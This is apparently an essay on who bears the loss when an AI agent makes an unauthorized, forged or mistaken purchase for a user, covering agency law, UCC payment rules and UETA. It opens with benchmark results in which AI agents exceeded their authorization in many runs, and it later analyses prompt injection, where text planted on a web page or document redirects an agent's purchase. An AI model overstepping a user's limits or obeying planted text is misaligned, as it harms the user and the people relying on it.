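The tests in which agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs come from AuthorizationBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026. For each of its 44 real cases, the benchmark lists the user's instruction, the results that count as completing it, and specific actions it does not authorize. In one task, the user wants to know why some code won't compile and lets the agent read a forum but not post there. An agent that posts the code in a forum reply and then reports the correct fix has completed the task but exceeded its authorization.

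They then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure to produce another 242 tasks. The agent could always finish the task without overstepping, but the simulated environment didn't block the unauthorized action. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused any proposal that went too far. Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) each ran in three harnesses at low and high reasoning effort, making 24 configurations, and each configuration attempted every task once. Another model judged the results. A human checked 100 of its verdicts on overstepping and agreed with 97.

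The rates ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both in OpenAI's harness with high reasoning effort. Even among completed runs, 19.1% included an unauthorized action. A run without an overstep also did not reliably predict that the next would be free of one. When the researchers repeated 30 of the tasks three times, 24.3% of the configuration-task pairs produced at least one overstep.

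In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm, such as to someone's safety, privacy, money or data, and in 20.8% when it would not. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Across the whole benchmark, tasks without such harm accounted for 36.6% of the overstepping.

More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%.

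Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. After adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower when the agent consulted the user. These figures don't establish that making agents ask would cut overstepping by a third, because the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked mainly in tasks where the boundary was easy to notice, or when they were already behaving cautiously.

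The timing of the questions also complicates a simple causal explanation. In 214 of the 313 overstepping runs in which the agent asked the user anything, every question came after the first unauthorized action. Those questions can't have prevented that action, but the runs still raise the overstepping rate for agents that asked, so a timely question might help more than the raw gap suggests. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign agents to ask or not to ask, preferably with real users, because the simulated user never got tired of questions or fell for misleading ones.

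### When the prompt states the limits

Test results also depend heavily on how much the prompt says about the limits. Qu and colleagues found this in May 2026 while building a benchmark of 500 scenarios for coding agents. They wrote two versions of each prompt in a preliminary set of 76 scenarios, differing only in whether a block of text stated what the user consented to. When Claude Code ran the model GLM-4.6, leaving out the block raised the rate of overstepping from 0% to 17.1%. When it ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%.

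An agent given an explicit list of what it may do only has to compare its plans with the list. It doesn't have to infer what the user would want, which is the ability the researchers set out to measure. A benchmark that includes such a list can therefore make agents look much better at respecting unstated limits than they are.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The 76 scenarios were hand-picked, and when the researchers also varied four other features of the tasks, the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The surrounding software made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, which ran with its permission checks off, and in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which stops and asks the user whether to continue. Although Ana did write her limits down, the practical suggestion for users is to do so and to prefer software that stops and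 asks.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this distortion by not showing the agent any statement of the boundary. But their approach makes it harder to draw legal conclusions from the results. Some of their tasks deliberately use vague instructions, or phrases with two plausible meanings, only one of which the user intended. The benchmark counts an agent that picks the wrong meaning as overstepping, but under the Restatement the agent may have had actual authority if its reading was reasonable. The 19.2% therefore measures how often agents did what users hadn't wanted, which overlaps with acting without legal authority but isn't the same.

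### Apparent authority

The agent had no actual authority to buy the $460 ticket, but the airline may still be able to hold Ana to the purchase. Under sections 2.03 and 3.03 of the Restatement, apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) contrasts this with actual authority, which depends on what the representative reasonably believes. In both cases, the belief must come from the principal's conduct.

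*4.6 Apparent Agency*, the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, explains when apparent agency exists. The principal's words or actions must have caused the other party to believe the agent had authority, and the other party must have relied on that belief to its detriment and with reasonable justification. Apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent", so the airline could not establish it just by showing that Ana's agent had announced a budget of $500.

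The instruction is stricter than the Restatement's definition because it requires detriment. In the Restatement, detriment appears in a separate rule, estoppel (section 2.05). That rule can make a person liable even if she never indicated that anyone was acting for her. It applies if she intentionally or carelessly caused the other party to believe that a transaction was on her account, and the other party justifiably changed its position because of that belief.

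This explains why secret limits on a representative's authority usually fail against outsiders. Edison's company had privately limited its representative's power to engage singers, but the singers could see only that the company had sent him to hire them. The company was the one that could have warned them, since it had created the appearance of a general power and privately restricted it. Section 2.06 extends the idea to principals whose existence the third party doesn't know about. Such a principal can't rely on private instructions that give the representative less authority than he would reasonably have appeared to have if the third party had known about the principal.

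### A logged-in account or a stored card

Ana never told the airline anything about her agent, but she signed in to her frequent-flyer account, where she had saved a card, and let the agent use both. The airline needs this to count as conduct on which it could base a belief about the agent's authority.

In the airline's favor, the user acted voluntarily, the airline recognizes her by her account, and she had saved her card there to buy tickets. But she gave the agent access where the airline couldn't see it, so the airline observed only a valid session, as it would have if a thief had her password. According to Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent*, proof that a linked account acted doesn't prove that the person behind it intended the specific transaction. In the Recovery Express case, an email address at the company's domain was not enough to give apparent authority to the man who bought the railcars.

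A customer account with a saved card is better evidence than an email address. Companies give out addresses for many purposes, whereas Ana opened an account with this particular merchant and saved a card there for payments. If she deliberately gave the agent access, a court could reasonably trace the airline's belief to her, but if a thief got in, the court could trace it to nothing she did, except perhaps being careless with the password.

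Even then, the apparent authority covers only what a merchant would expect from such an account. That easily includes one economy ticket at an ordinary fare, but not forty tickets for strangers or a transfer of all her miles to an account opened that morning.

If the agent filled in the booking form as Ana and gave no sign that it was software, the airline had no belief about anyone's authority to act for her, because it thought it was dealing with Ana herself. Estoppel fits these facts better, and its requirement of detriment could help Ana. The airline has hardly changed its position if she objects ten minutes after the booking and it can resell the seat at the same price, but it has lost the sale if she objects after the flight has left. The airline would no doubt prefer to rely on attribution and argue that a tool's order is its user's order, because it would not then have to show detriment.

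Banks are in a stronger position than merchants here. Goodwin considers it largely settled that, between a user and her bank, the user is generally responsible for what happens after she hands over her credentials. Payment law has its own rules on this, including a version of apparent authority for credit cards.

Ana may still be bound by the agent's actions after she disconnects it. Under section 3.11, apparent authority can outlast actual authority. It lasts as long as the third party can reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority. If Ana withdraws her permission but leaves the session open and the card on file, the airline has no way to know that she has withdrawn it.

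### When the merchant knows it is dealing with software

Some agents do identify themselves, and a merchant can often recognize others by how they behave. Apparent authority may still apply when the merchant knows it is dealing with a program, even if a program can't be an agent. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article about customer-service chatbots, argues that the existing doctrine already covers AI systems without treating them as legal persons. Section 2.03 gives this some support because it refers to the power of "an agent or other actor" and so doesn't require a real agency relationship.

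But the article concerns businesses, and a business that puts a chatbot on its own website presents it to every customer as a source of answers. Ana has done nothing comparable in public. If her provider advertises that its agent never buys without approval, the airline could trace that statement to her only if she had adopted it in some way.

Knowing that the buyer is software might also make the merchant's belief that the purchase is authorized less reasonable, since the merchant knows that users set spending limits and that agents sometimes ignore them. But human assistants also have spending limits and sometimes ignore them, and the law has never required a shop to call the employer before selling an assistant a box of paper. For an ordinary purchase, knowing that the buyer is software probably changes little.

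Whether a seller knows that software placed an order should matter more when the order is strange. Desai and Riedl mention one scholar's worry that an agent might order a thousand pizzas. A pizzeria that believes a person placed the order can suppose there is a large party. If it knows the order came from software, an error is an obvious alternative explanation, and it could check with the customer before cooking.

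A user is not bound beyond a limit that the merchant knows about. Some payment systems can send the merchant a signed record of what the user allowed, and an airline that has received a limit of $400 cannot reasonably believe that the agent may spend $460. This rule gives merchants a reason not to look at such records. Courts could remove that reason by holding that a merchant acts unreasonably if it ignores a limit it could easily have read.

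### Ratification

A user can also become bound by approving an unauthorized purchase after it happens. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), the Ninth Circuit used the Restatement's definition of ratification, under which an earlier act that the principal affirms has the same effect as if the representative had actual authority from the start.

Flemming Kristensen received an unlawful text advertising loans. He sued three lenders and two marketing companies, arguing that they had ratified the texts by accepting the benefits of the campaign. The lenders and one of the marketing companies could not ratify the texts, because the sender had neither acted for them nor claimed to. The sender had no contract with the lenders and had never heard of them. The other marketing company had hired the sender, but it had not ratified the texts either, because it didn't know they were illegal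 and a contract for ordinary text-message marketing gave it no reason to investigate.

A program that books in Ana's name can't legally be her agent, so it might not meet the first condition, but this is unlikely to matter much. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary reports that in *Henderson v. USA Funds*, the same court held that a principal can ratify the acts of someone "who is not an agent but pretends to be." A court that regards the software as Ana's tool could reach a similar result by finding that she accepted the contract herself when she kept the ticket.

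Knowledge is the harder condition. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that the principal's consent must be informed and specific. In one of her cases, an attorney settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without authority and ran off with the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund that protects clients from dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping it. The court refused to treat this as ratification without further inquiry into the facts. Nothing the client had signed indicated that taking the fund's money would ratify the settlement.

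Courts differ on how much the principal must know. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of all relevant events. The Restatement requires knowledge of the material facts, except when the principal approves the act knowing that her knowledge is incomplete. The exception also covers a principal who knew of facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, but who approved the act without investigating. In an illustration that the Ninth Circuit borrowed, a representative buys a chandelier taken from an old building. The principal approves the purchase without an inspection and so takes the risk that the chandelier needs expensive rewiring.

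### Keeping the ticket

Suppose the agent reports, "Your return flight to Lisbon is booked," and gives the dates and times but not the price or the refund terms. Ana adds the flight to her calendar and thinks no more about it.

Ana hasn't ratified the purchase, because she didn't know the price or the refund terms. Both are clearly material, since they are where the agent exceeded her instructions. The agent's log contains both, but treating everything in the log as known to Ana would make the requirement that she know the material facts meaningless, because an agent that overstepped could satisfy it just by recording what it had done.

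The summary's silence about the price probably doesn't give her reason to inquire. She had set a limit, and a brief confirmation is what one would expect if the agent had kept to it. But if she also read a card alert for $460, she would know that the agent had exceeded her price limit, and a reasonable person would check whether it had followed her other limit. If she did nothing, she would risk being taken to have accepted the non-refundable fare as well. An unread airline receipt in her inbox is a closer case, though the Restatement's wording favors her because it refers to facts the principal knew, not facts she could have found.

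Now suppose she learns everything a week before departure and takes the flight. DeMott notes that courts can infer consent when a principal receives and keeps the benefit of an unauthorized act, and using the ticket with full knowledge is strong evidence of consent. The result changes if she learns the truth only after coming home. In *Martin v. Hickman*, decided by the Arkansas Supreme Court in 1897, a principal resold property before learning that his representative had exceeded his authority in buying it. Because he could no longer return the property, he had not ratified the purchase by taking the benefit. Ana can't return a flight she has taken either, though she might have to pay a fair price for it under other rules.

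Even an explicit approval may not be final. Under California Civil Code Section 2314, a principal may rescind a ratification she made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts. If Ana had replied "great, thanks" to the agent's summary, she could try to withdraw her approval after learning about the fare.

Ana can't ratify only the parts of the purchase she likes, such as keeping the seat but paying only $400, or keeping the low price but gaining the right to a refund. Most legal systems refuse such partial ratification, DeMott explains, because it would impose on the other party a contract it never made. Ratification also makes Ana responsible for how the agent obtained the deal. If the agent got a student discount by falsely stating that she was a student, she takes on the legal consequences of that statement when she ratifies the purchase.

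She can't wait indefinitely either, since that would let her keep the ticket if fares rise and disown it if they fall. US law limits this advantage by letting the merchant withdraw before she ratifies, whereas under English law her later ratification overrides the withdrawal. German law lets the merchant demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence after that as a refusal. Silence can count as approval, however, if past dealings have given the merchant reason to understand it that way. Past tolerance can also enlarge the agent's actual authority. If Ana has knowingly let several tickets at $420 and $430 pass without comment, a reasonable agent receiving her next instruction might conclude that the limit is approximate.

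Often she will use the ticket only because the money has already been spent. Ratification normally releases the representative from the principal's claims, but in the United States it doesn't when the principal ratifies to avoid a loss. In DeMott's example, a representative lends the principal's money without authority to a borrower who then becomes insolvent. The principal files a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what she can, and the representative remains liable to her. By analogy, if Ana flies to avoid wasting $460, she has probably accepted the contract with the airline but kept any claim she has against the provider.

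## Forged authorization

In commercial law, a forgery is an act presented as someone's when that person neither did it nor authorized it. Unlike the agent that overspent Ana's budget, a thief who buys the same ticket with her stolen password is not doing a job she assigned.

US law has detailed rules for dividing the loss from a forged check or forged bank transfer between the person whose name was misused and the person who relied on it. These rules don't govern an order for a plane ticket, but a court could draw on them by analogy.

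### Forged checks

Article 3 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that US states have enacted with local variations, covers checks and promissory notes. Suppose Carl signs Ana's name on one of her checks without her permission. Under section 3-403 (Nebraska Legislature, *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 3-403*), an unauthorized signature doesn't bind the person named, but it does bind the signer to anyone who pays the check in good faith or takes it for value. According to the official comment published by the D.C. Council, Carl owes the full amount of the check, not just damages for pretending to have authority.

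"Unauthorized" is broader than "forged". According to the comment, it also covers a signature by someone who exceeds their authority, such as a bookkeeper who is allowed to sign checks for up to $1,000 but signs one for $5,000. Her employer is still bound if she had apparent authority to sign the larger check.

A genuine signature can also be insufficient. If an organization requires two signatures and a check has only one, the organization's signature is unauthorized. A company that requires two employees to approve an agent's larger purchases could similarly argue that an order only one of them approved was unauthorized.

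A forged signature can still bind the person named in two situations. She may ratify it, for instance by keeping the proceeds once she knows about the forgery, although this doesn't protect the forger from prosecution. Her own carelessness may also bind her. Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 3-406*, if her failure to use ordinary care "substantially contributes" to the forgery, she can't assert the forgery against someone who paid or took the check in good faith.

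Suppose a shop leaves its checkbook and signature stamp on the counter, a visitor uses them to write a $1,000 check, and the bank carelessly pays it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Negligence contributing to forged signature or alteration of instrument* divides the loss between the shop and the bank according to how much each one's carelessness contributed to it. If a court attributed 70% of the loss to the shop's carelessness, the shop would bear $700 and the bank $300.

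The UCC measures a business's ordinary care by the reasonable commercial standards of its trade and area, according to NCLC's *Uniform Commercial Code Provisions on Checking* (2019), a consumer-law reference. A bank that processes checks by machine doesn't have to examine each one if it follows its own procedures and they don't depart unreasonably from general banking practice. The definition of ordinary care doesn't cover consumers. It would also be hard to apply to a business that runs an AI agent, because there is little established practice for guarding one.

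### Proving whose act it was

Applying these rules requires first knowing who acted. Under section 9 of UETA, a party may prove that an electronic signature was someone's act "in any manner", including by "a showing of the efficacy of any security procedure". The airline could therefore show that its identity check works well enough to make it likely that the order came from Ana.

A security procedure under UETA can be as simple as a PIN or a phone call, or as elaborate as a cryptographic system. The drafters at the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws attached no legal presumption to using one, so a strong procedure is only more persuasive evidence than a weak one. They also noted that someone may use a private cryptographic key "solely as an access device with no intention to sign", which means a login with the key doesn't prove that the person signed anything.

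Two California employers that relied on this kind of evidence lost because they couldn't show who had entered a name on a screen. In *Ruiz v. Moss Bros.* (2014), a service technician sued a car dealership over unpaid overtime, and the dealership tried to move his claims to private arbitration. According to Midpage's case summary, *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto*, the dealership relied on an electronic agreement with his name on it and a declaration from its business manager, Mary Main, that he had signed it. Ruiz said he didn't remember signing the agreement and wouldn't have agreed to its terms.

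Main stated that employees had to use a unique login and password to sign the form, the legal news site JD Supra reports. But she only asserted that Ruiz had signed this one, without explaining how she knew. In a passage of the decision quoted by Shaw Law Group (2015), the court said she could have explained that only someone using Ruiz's login could have placed his name there, and that the printed date and time, September 21, 2011, at 11:47 a.m., recorded when that happened.

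In *Fabian v. Renovate America, Inc.* (California Court of Appeal, 2019), Rosa Fabian said that she had discussed financing for solar panels only by phone and had never received anything to sign. The company's contract bore her name, the words "DocuSigned by:", a 15-digit code and the statement "ID Verification Complete". A compliance director declared that Fabian had "entered into" it.

The company offered no evidence about how DocuSign, the electronic signature service, had worked in this case. It didn't show who had sent her the contract, how her signature got onto it, or how anyone had verified that she was the signer. The director didn't explain what the code meant either. The trial judge had given both sides extra time to gather evidence on the signature, but the company still didn't provide this information.

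Neither decision established that someone had forged the signature. Once Fabian denied signing, the company had to prove that the signature was more likely than not hers, and the trial judge wasn't persuaded. The appeal court asked only whether the company's evidence was so strong that the judge had to accept it. It also repeated a remark from *Ruiz* that the burden of authenticating an electronic signature "is not great".

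Another employer met that burden in a California case reported by Orrick (2016). Its declaration described the security procedures, showed that only someone using the employee's unique credentials could have entered his name, and gave the date, time and IP address of the signature. By contrast, Proskauer's *Garcia v. Stoneledge Furniture LLC, 102 Cal. App. 5th 41 (2024)* (2024) describes an employer that lost because its evidence didn't show that only the employee could have signed.

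Credentials are also weaker evidence if someone else created them. The California Court of Appeal's *Nampeera v. CMG Mortgage* (2026) describes a dispute in which two employees said their employer had set up their email accounts and passwords. The trial court found that DocuSign's unique code for each signed document didn't solve this problem, because it didn't show that each employee had a private login.

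Ana gave her agent access to her account, so a valid login no longer shows that she personally approved a purchase. The airline may not need to prove that she did, since the comment to section 9 treats her electronic agent's acts as hers. But if the dispute is about whether she clicked "approve" herself, a step that the agent can't perform, such as a fingerprint check on her phone, would be better evidence.

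### Forged payment orders

Article 4A of the UCC covers payment orders, which are instructions to a bank to pay someone. It mainly concerns transfers between businesses and excludes transfers covered by the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which has separate rules for consumers.

The official comments to Article 4A, published by the South Carolina General Assembly, explain why the article moved away from agency law. A bank often acts on a message that appears on a computer screen, and it can't know who caused it to appear, so asking whether that person had authority doesn't help. The bank can instead test the message by a method it has agreed on with its customer.

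The Code of Virginia's *Issue and Acceptance of Payment Order* contains a current version of the rules. Under section 4A-202(a), an order is the customer's if the customer authorized it or is bound by it under agency law. Under section 4A-202(b), an order can also be effective as the customer's "whether or not authorized" if the customer and the bank agreed to verify orders by a security procedure and that procedure is commercially reasonable. The bank must also prove that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any recorded instruction from the customer restricting which orders to accept.

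That last requirement lets a business with an AI agent protect itself by giving its payment limits to the bank. The bank won't know about a $40,000 limit that the business gives only to the agent. But if the business also instructs the bank, in a record and early enough for the bank to act on it, the bank ordinarily can't ignore the limit and still treat a larger order as effective. This doesn't apply if the instruction conflicts with the business's agreement with the bank.

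"Security procedure" has a narrower meaning here than in UETA. It has to be established by agreement, so a check that the bank runs on its own initiative doesn't count. Under Virginia's text, which the state amended in 2024, requiring orders to come from a known email address, IP address or phone number doesn't count by itself either.

A judge decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable based on the customer's wishes and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. A customer that refuses a reasonable procedure and chooses a weaker one may be bound by orders that pass the weaker one, if it agreed to this in a record.

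Courts have applied this standard with different results. Bernstein Shur (2014) contrasts *Patco*, a 2012 federal appeals decision in favor of the customer, with *Choice Escrow* in 2014. The bank in *Choice Escrow* had offered passwords, daily transfer limits, a further authentication system called PassMark and "dual control", according to The Arizona Banker (2014). The court found these measures reasonable and rejected the argument that a person at the bank had to review every order. A business therefore can't assume that someone at its bank will review a strange order from its agent.

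Even after a bank has satisfied section 4A-202(b), the customer has a way to shift the loss back. Under section 4A-203, it must prove that the order was not caused, directly or indirectly, by either of these:

- a person it had ever entrusted with duties concerning payment orders or the security procedure
- a person who gained access to its transmitting facilities, or who got information that helped breach the procedure from a source the customer controlled

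It does not matter how that person got the access or information, or whether the customer was at fault. According to the official comment, a thief needs confidential information to defeat a reasonable procedure, and must have obtained it from either the customer's side or the bank's. The South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (1995) also reproduces the drafters' division of responsibilities, in which banks make good procedures available and customers supervise their employees and guard their access.

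### A $50,000 example

Suppose a criminal sends a payment order in the name of Ana's employer, a small importer, and the company's bank pays $50,000 into the criminal's account. Nobody at the company authorized the order, and nothing the company did gave the criminal apparent authority. Who bears the loss depends on the remaining facts.

| What happened | Who bears the $50,000 |
|---|---|
| The bank and the company had agreed only that the bank would check the sender's email address. | The bank, because this wasn't a security procedure. |
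| They had agreed on a reasonable procedure with passwords and a second employee's approval, but the bank didn't wait for the second approval. | The bank, because it didn't follow the procedure. |
| The bank followed the procedure, and the criminal had stolen the codes from the bookkeeper's laptop. | The company, even if the bookkeeper had been careful. |
| The bank followed the procedure, and the company proves that the codes came from the bank's own systems, with no help from the company's side. | The bank, under section 4A-203. |
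| The bank followed the procedure, and nobody can find out how the criminal got the codes. | The company, because it has to prove the exception. |

When the bank bears the loss, it must refund the $50,000 with interest. The company must report the order within a reasonable time, at most 90 days after the bank notifies it of the payment or debit. If the company carelessly misses that deadline, it loses the interest but not the refund. The bank can agree in advance to take more of the risk. If the bank had agreed to bear 40% of such losses, the company would lose $30,000 in the laptop case.

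Article 4A is much harsher in the laptop case than the rule for checks. A business can lose its objection to a forged check because it was careless, but under Article 4A it can lose $50,000 without doing anything wrong.

These rules may change. In February 2026, the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced a joint committee with the American Law Institute on fraudulent checks and wire transfers. The committee will study, on a "fast track", how Articles 3, 4 and 4A allocate fraud losses, and it may draft amendments. Courts continue to apply the existing rules. In July 2026, a federal court in Michigan dismissed a suit against Fifth Third Bank over $2 million in fraudulent transfers, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Eastern District of Michigan dismisses $2 million wire fraud suit* (2026).

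### The redirected agent

In one version of Ana's purchase, text that an outsider planted on a travel page redirected her agent to the $460 non-refundable ticket. Nobody stole her password. The agent was using her real account in a session she had opened, but she never decided to buy this ticket.

She didn't authorize the purchase, but it's less clear whether to treat it as a forgery or as a misuse of access she had entrusted to the agent. If it's a forgery, the airline generally can't hold her to the purchase unless she ratified it or her own conduct prevents her from objecting. If it's misuse, the airline can rely on the ordinary rules about representatives who exceed their instructions and has a better chance of keeping the sale.

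The argument for calling this forgery is that the outsider chose the purchase, but the airline received it as Ana's choice. He didn't need to type her name himself to forge her authorization. If a visitor slips his own letter into a machine that stamps Ana's signature, the letter is a forgery even though the machine and the signature are hers. The usual reason for holding people to what their tools do is also weaker here, because the outsider was in effect using the tool for this purchase.

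Article 4A gives this argument some support. When a criminal changes the recipient on a payment order that the customer really sent, the official comment treats the altered order the same as one the criminal invented. By analogy, the fact that Ana started the task doesn't make the altered purchase hers.

However, the criminal in the drafters' example changed the order after the customer had sent it, whereas Ana's order was already wrong when it left her agent. The agent's job, unlike the stamping machine's, included reading strangers' web pages and choosing what to buy. If a human assistant bought a bad ticket because of a dishonest review, we would say that someone had deceived him, not that the order was forged. The airline could still hold his employer to an ordinary purchase within his apparent authority.

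The comparison with the assistant works well if the planted text merely lied about the fare, but less well if the agent treated the text as a new instruction from Ana. Someone who hands an assistant a note falsely signed by the assistant's employer has forged the note, not the order the assistant then places. The redirected agent's case seems similar, because the outsider forged an instruction to the agent, which then misused its access to Ana's account.

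On this view, Ana has a strong argument against her provider that the instruction wasn't hers, but the airline can reasonably argue that the order came from software she chose and connected to her account.

Suppose text planted in a supplier's document leads the importer's agent to send the $50,000 order. The order may pass the bank's security procedure because the agent has the right credentials. The procedure checks where the order came from but can't show who decided to send it. The company would then have to rely on section 4A-203 and prove that nobody in either of its two categories caused the order.

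The company could argue that the outsider never had access to its transmitting facilities, since he never logged in or saw a code. The bank could reply that he had access because he controlled the software that sends the company's orders, and that the section applies regardless of how he got that access. The wording permits either argument, but the bank's fits the section's purpose better because the weakness was on the customer's side. The bank might also argue that the agent's provider was a "person" entrusted with payment duties, even though the agent itself isn't one.

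Proving the forgery is also difficult for Ana. UETA's drafters expected security procedures to help answer a claim that "a hacker intervened", but Ana agrees that the login was valid, so proof of a valid login doesn't resolve her claim. She needs the agent's logs to show what it read and when it stopped following her limits. If the airline proves that her agent placed the order, then under the comment to section 9, she has to establish the forgery.

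Ana's own care might matter too. It would be hard to call her careless for using a well-known agent with its normal settings, but easier if she had turned off its safety checks after a warning. The airline may also have been careless if the planted text was in a customer review on its website. Section 3-406 doesn't apply to online orders, but its method of dividing losses would suit this case. If a court put a quarter of the responsibility on Ana and the rest on the airline, she would bear $115 of the $460 fare and the airline $345.

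## Mistaken authorization

A mistaken order comes from Ana or from software working for her, but it isn't the order she meant to place. It generally binds her, whereas a forged order, which someone else places in her name, generally doesn't unless an exception applies. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005) gives commercial certainty as the reason for judging agreement by outward signs. A mistaken party therefore needs a specific rule to get out of the contract.

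### Four sources of error

Which rule might help Ana depends on where the error arose.

- **Ana makes a slip.** She types 10 instead of 1 in the box for passengers, or tells her agent that her limit is $4,000 when she means $400.
- **Her agent misreads something.** The fare page says that airport taxes are refundable, and the agent concludes that the whole fare is.
- **The airline's system has a fault.** It displays a refundable fare of $390, then charges $460 and issues a non-refundable ticket.
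- **The two systems interact badly.** The airline's system holds a fare for ten minutes and then substitutes the next one available, and the agent takes eleven minutes to fill in the form. Both programs worked as designed, but nobody chose the resulting purchase.

An agent that misreads the fare rules is trying to follow Ana's instructions, unlike one that sees the limit and ignores it. Lawmakers wrote most of the special rules on electronic mistakes to cover human slips, and those rules fit the other three sources poorly.

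### Section 10 of UETA

Section 10 applies when a change or error occurs in a transmission between the parties. In an example from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a buyer wants 100 widgets. It is an error if the buyer types 1,000 by mistake, and a change if the buyer sends an order for 100 but its system turns this into 1,000.

Paragraph (1) applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting changes or errors. If one party follows the procedure and the other doesn't, the first can avoid the effect of a faulty record that the second would have caught by following it. The rule covers both human and machine errors.

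Paragraph (2) protects an individual who makes an error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", if that electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. On learning of the error, the individual must meet three conditions:

1. She promptly notifies the other party of the error and says that she didn't intend to be bound by the record.
2. She takes reasonable steps to return what she received, or to destroy it if the other party tells her to.
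3. She hasn't used or received any benefit or value from it.

Suppose Ana books on the airline's website herself, types 10 passengers, and the site charges her without letting her review the order. She notices the mistake when the receipt arrives, writes to the airline that evening, and follows its instructions for canceling. She hasn't flown, so she can undo the order.

The third condition can be severe. According to the drafters' comment, someone who bought information has benefited by having access to it, so she can't undo the deal even if she sends the information back. She also can't undo the deal if what she received changed in value before she could return it, because returning it wouldn't restore the seller's position. An airline could try this argument against a customer who reported her error the day before departure.

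A merchant can avoid paragraph (2) by adding a confirmation screen, which the drafters wanted to encourage. Most online shops have one, so the paragraph probably helps few customers today.

Paragraph (3) leaves everything else to the parties' contract and other law, including the law of mistake. Paragraph (4) prevents the parties from contracting out of paragraphs (2) and (3), so the airline can't use its standard terms to remove Ana's right.

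### When the user's own agent makes the error

Paragraph (2) was written for a person dealing with a merchant's automated system, but in Ana's case, her own AI agent misread the fare rules.

Ana can argue that the paragraph still protects her. The airline relies on section 9 to treat the agent's order as her act and hold her to the purchase, so the agent's misreading should count as her error too. Otherwise, the airline would be attributing the order to Ana while refusing her a refund on the ground that the mistake behind it was the agent's.

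The wording counts against her, however. Section 9 refers to a "person", which includes companies, whereas paragraph (2) refers to an "individual". The Act's definition of an electronic agent also contrasts what the program does with "review or action by an individual". The comment to section 10 says that paragraph (2) covers only errors by individuals, and that an error resulting from the electronic agent is a "system error" that falls under paragraph (1) or (3). The drafters may have been thinking only of the merchant's machine when they wrote about system errors, but paragraph (2) would still be limited to individuals. A court would most likely hold that it doesn't cover an agent's misreading.

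More surprisingly, Ana may lose the protection even when the slip is her own. If she mistakenly tells her agent that her limit is $4,000, she makes the error in dealing with her own electronic agent, not the airline's, and her agent passes on exactly what she asked for. By delegating the booking, she gives up a right she would have had if she had made the slip on the airline's website.

Paragraph (1) is more promising, but it requires the parties to have agreed on a procedure in advance. Suppose Ana and the airline have agreed, through the terms of a booking service, that every order will include the buyer's price limit and refund requirement, and that the airline's system will reject any order that doesn't match them. Her agent sends an order for $460 with her $400 limit, and the airline's system skips the check. Ana can avoid the order because she followed the procedure, the airline didn't,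 and the check would have revealed the error.

Without such an agreement, she has to rely on the law of mistake under paragraph (3). The comment summarizes one American rule, from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which lets a mistaken party avoid the contract if she doesn't bear the risk of the mistake and the other party had reason to know of it. The comment doesn't explain how an airline could have reason to know of a mistake when only its computer handled the order.

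### Article 14 of the UN Convention

The UN Convention on electronic communications (United Nations, 2005), in force since March 2013, has a similar rule for business contracts. Under article 14, a natural person who makes an "input error" when dealing with another party's automated system can withdraw the part of the message containing the error if the system gave no opportunity to correct it. The person must notify the other party as soon as possible and must not have used or received any material benefit from the goods or services.

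Unlike UETA, article 14 doesn't make returning the goods a separate condition. It also gives the right to withdraw to the party on whose behalf the person was acting, so if Ana mistypes an order at work, her employer can withdraw it. UETA lets Ana avoid the effect of the erroneous record, whereas article 14 covers only the erroneous portion.

The right to withdraw part of an order doesn't include a right to correct it. If an employer withdraws the number 10 from an employee's order for tickets, it can't insist on buying one ticket instead, and without a quantity the order may be too vague to form a contract. UNCITRAL's *Explanatory note on the Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications* (2006) says that a right to correct errors would have added costs for those running the systems and might have forced a seller to keep its original offer open for the corrected order.

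Article 14 is clearer than UETA about errors by the user's own software. The note says the article covers only errors made by a natural person, "as opposite to a computer or other machine". The drafters considered whether someone should escape responsibility for erroneous messages from her own system that she couldn't reasonably have anticipated. They thought the answer might depend on how much control she had over the software, and left the question to the courts.

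The note also explains why human slips needed a special rule. Some countries let a mistaken party out of a contract only if the other side knew or should have known of the mistake, which is almost impossible to prove when the other side is an automated process. Article 14 removes this difficulty for typing errors but not for errors by software. Two disputes in Singapore show how much the difficulty matters.

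### Buyers who knew the price was wrong

On January 8, 2003, an employee at a training session accidentally uploaded practice figures to three live shopping websites. The price of a commercial laser printer fell from S$3,854 to S$66, and the number 55 replaced its description. Nobody at the seller noticed for five days. According to the Singapore High Court's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2004), six friends ordered 1,606 printers, worth about S$6.2 million, for a total of S$105,996 in the early hours of January 13. The seller's system confirmed their orders within minutes.

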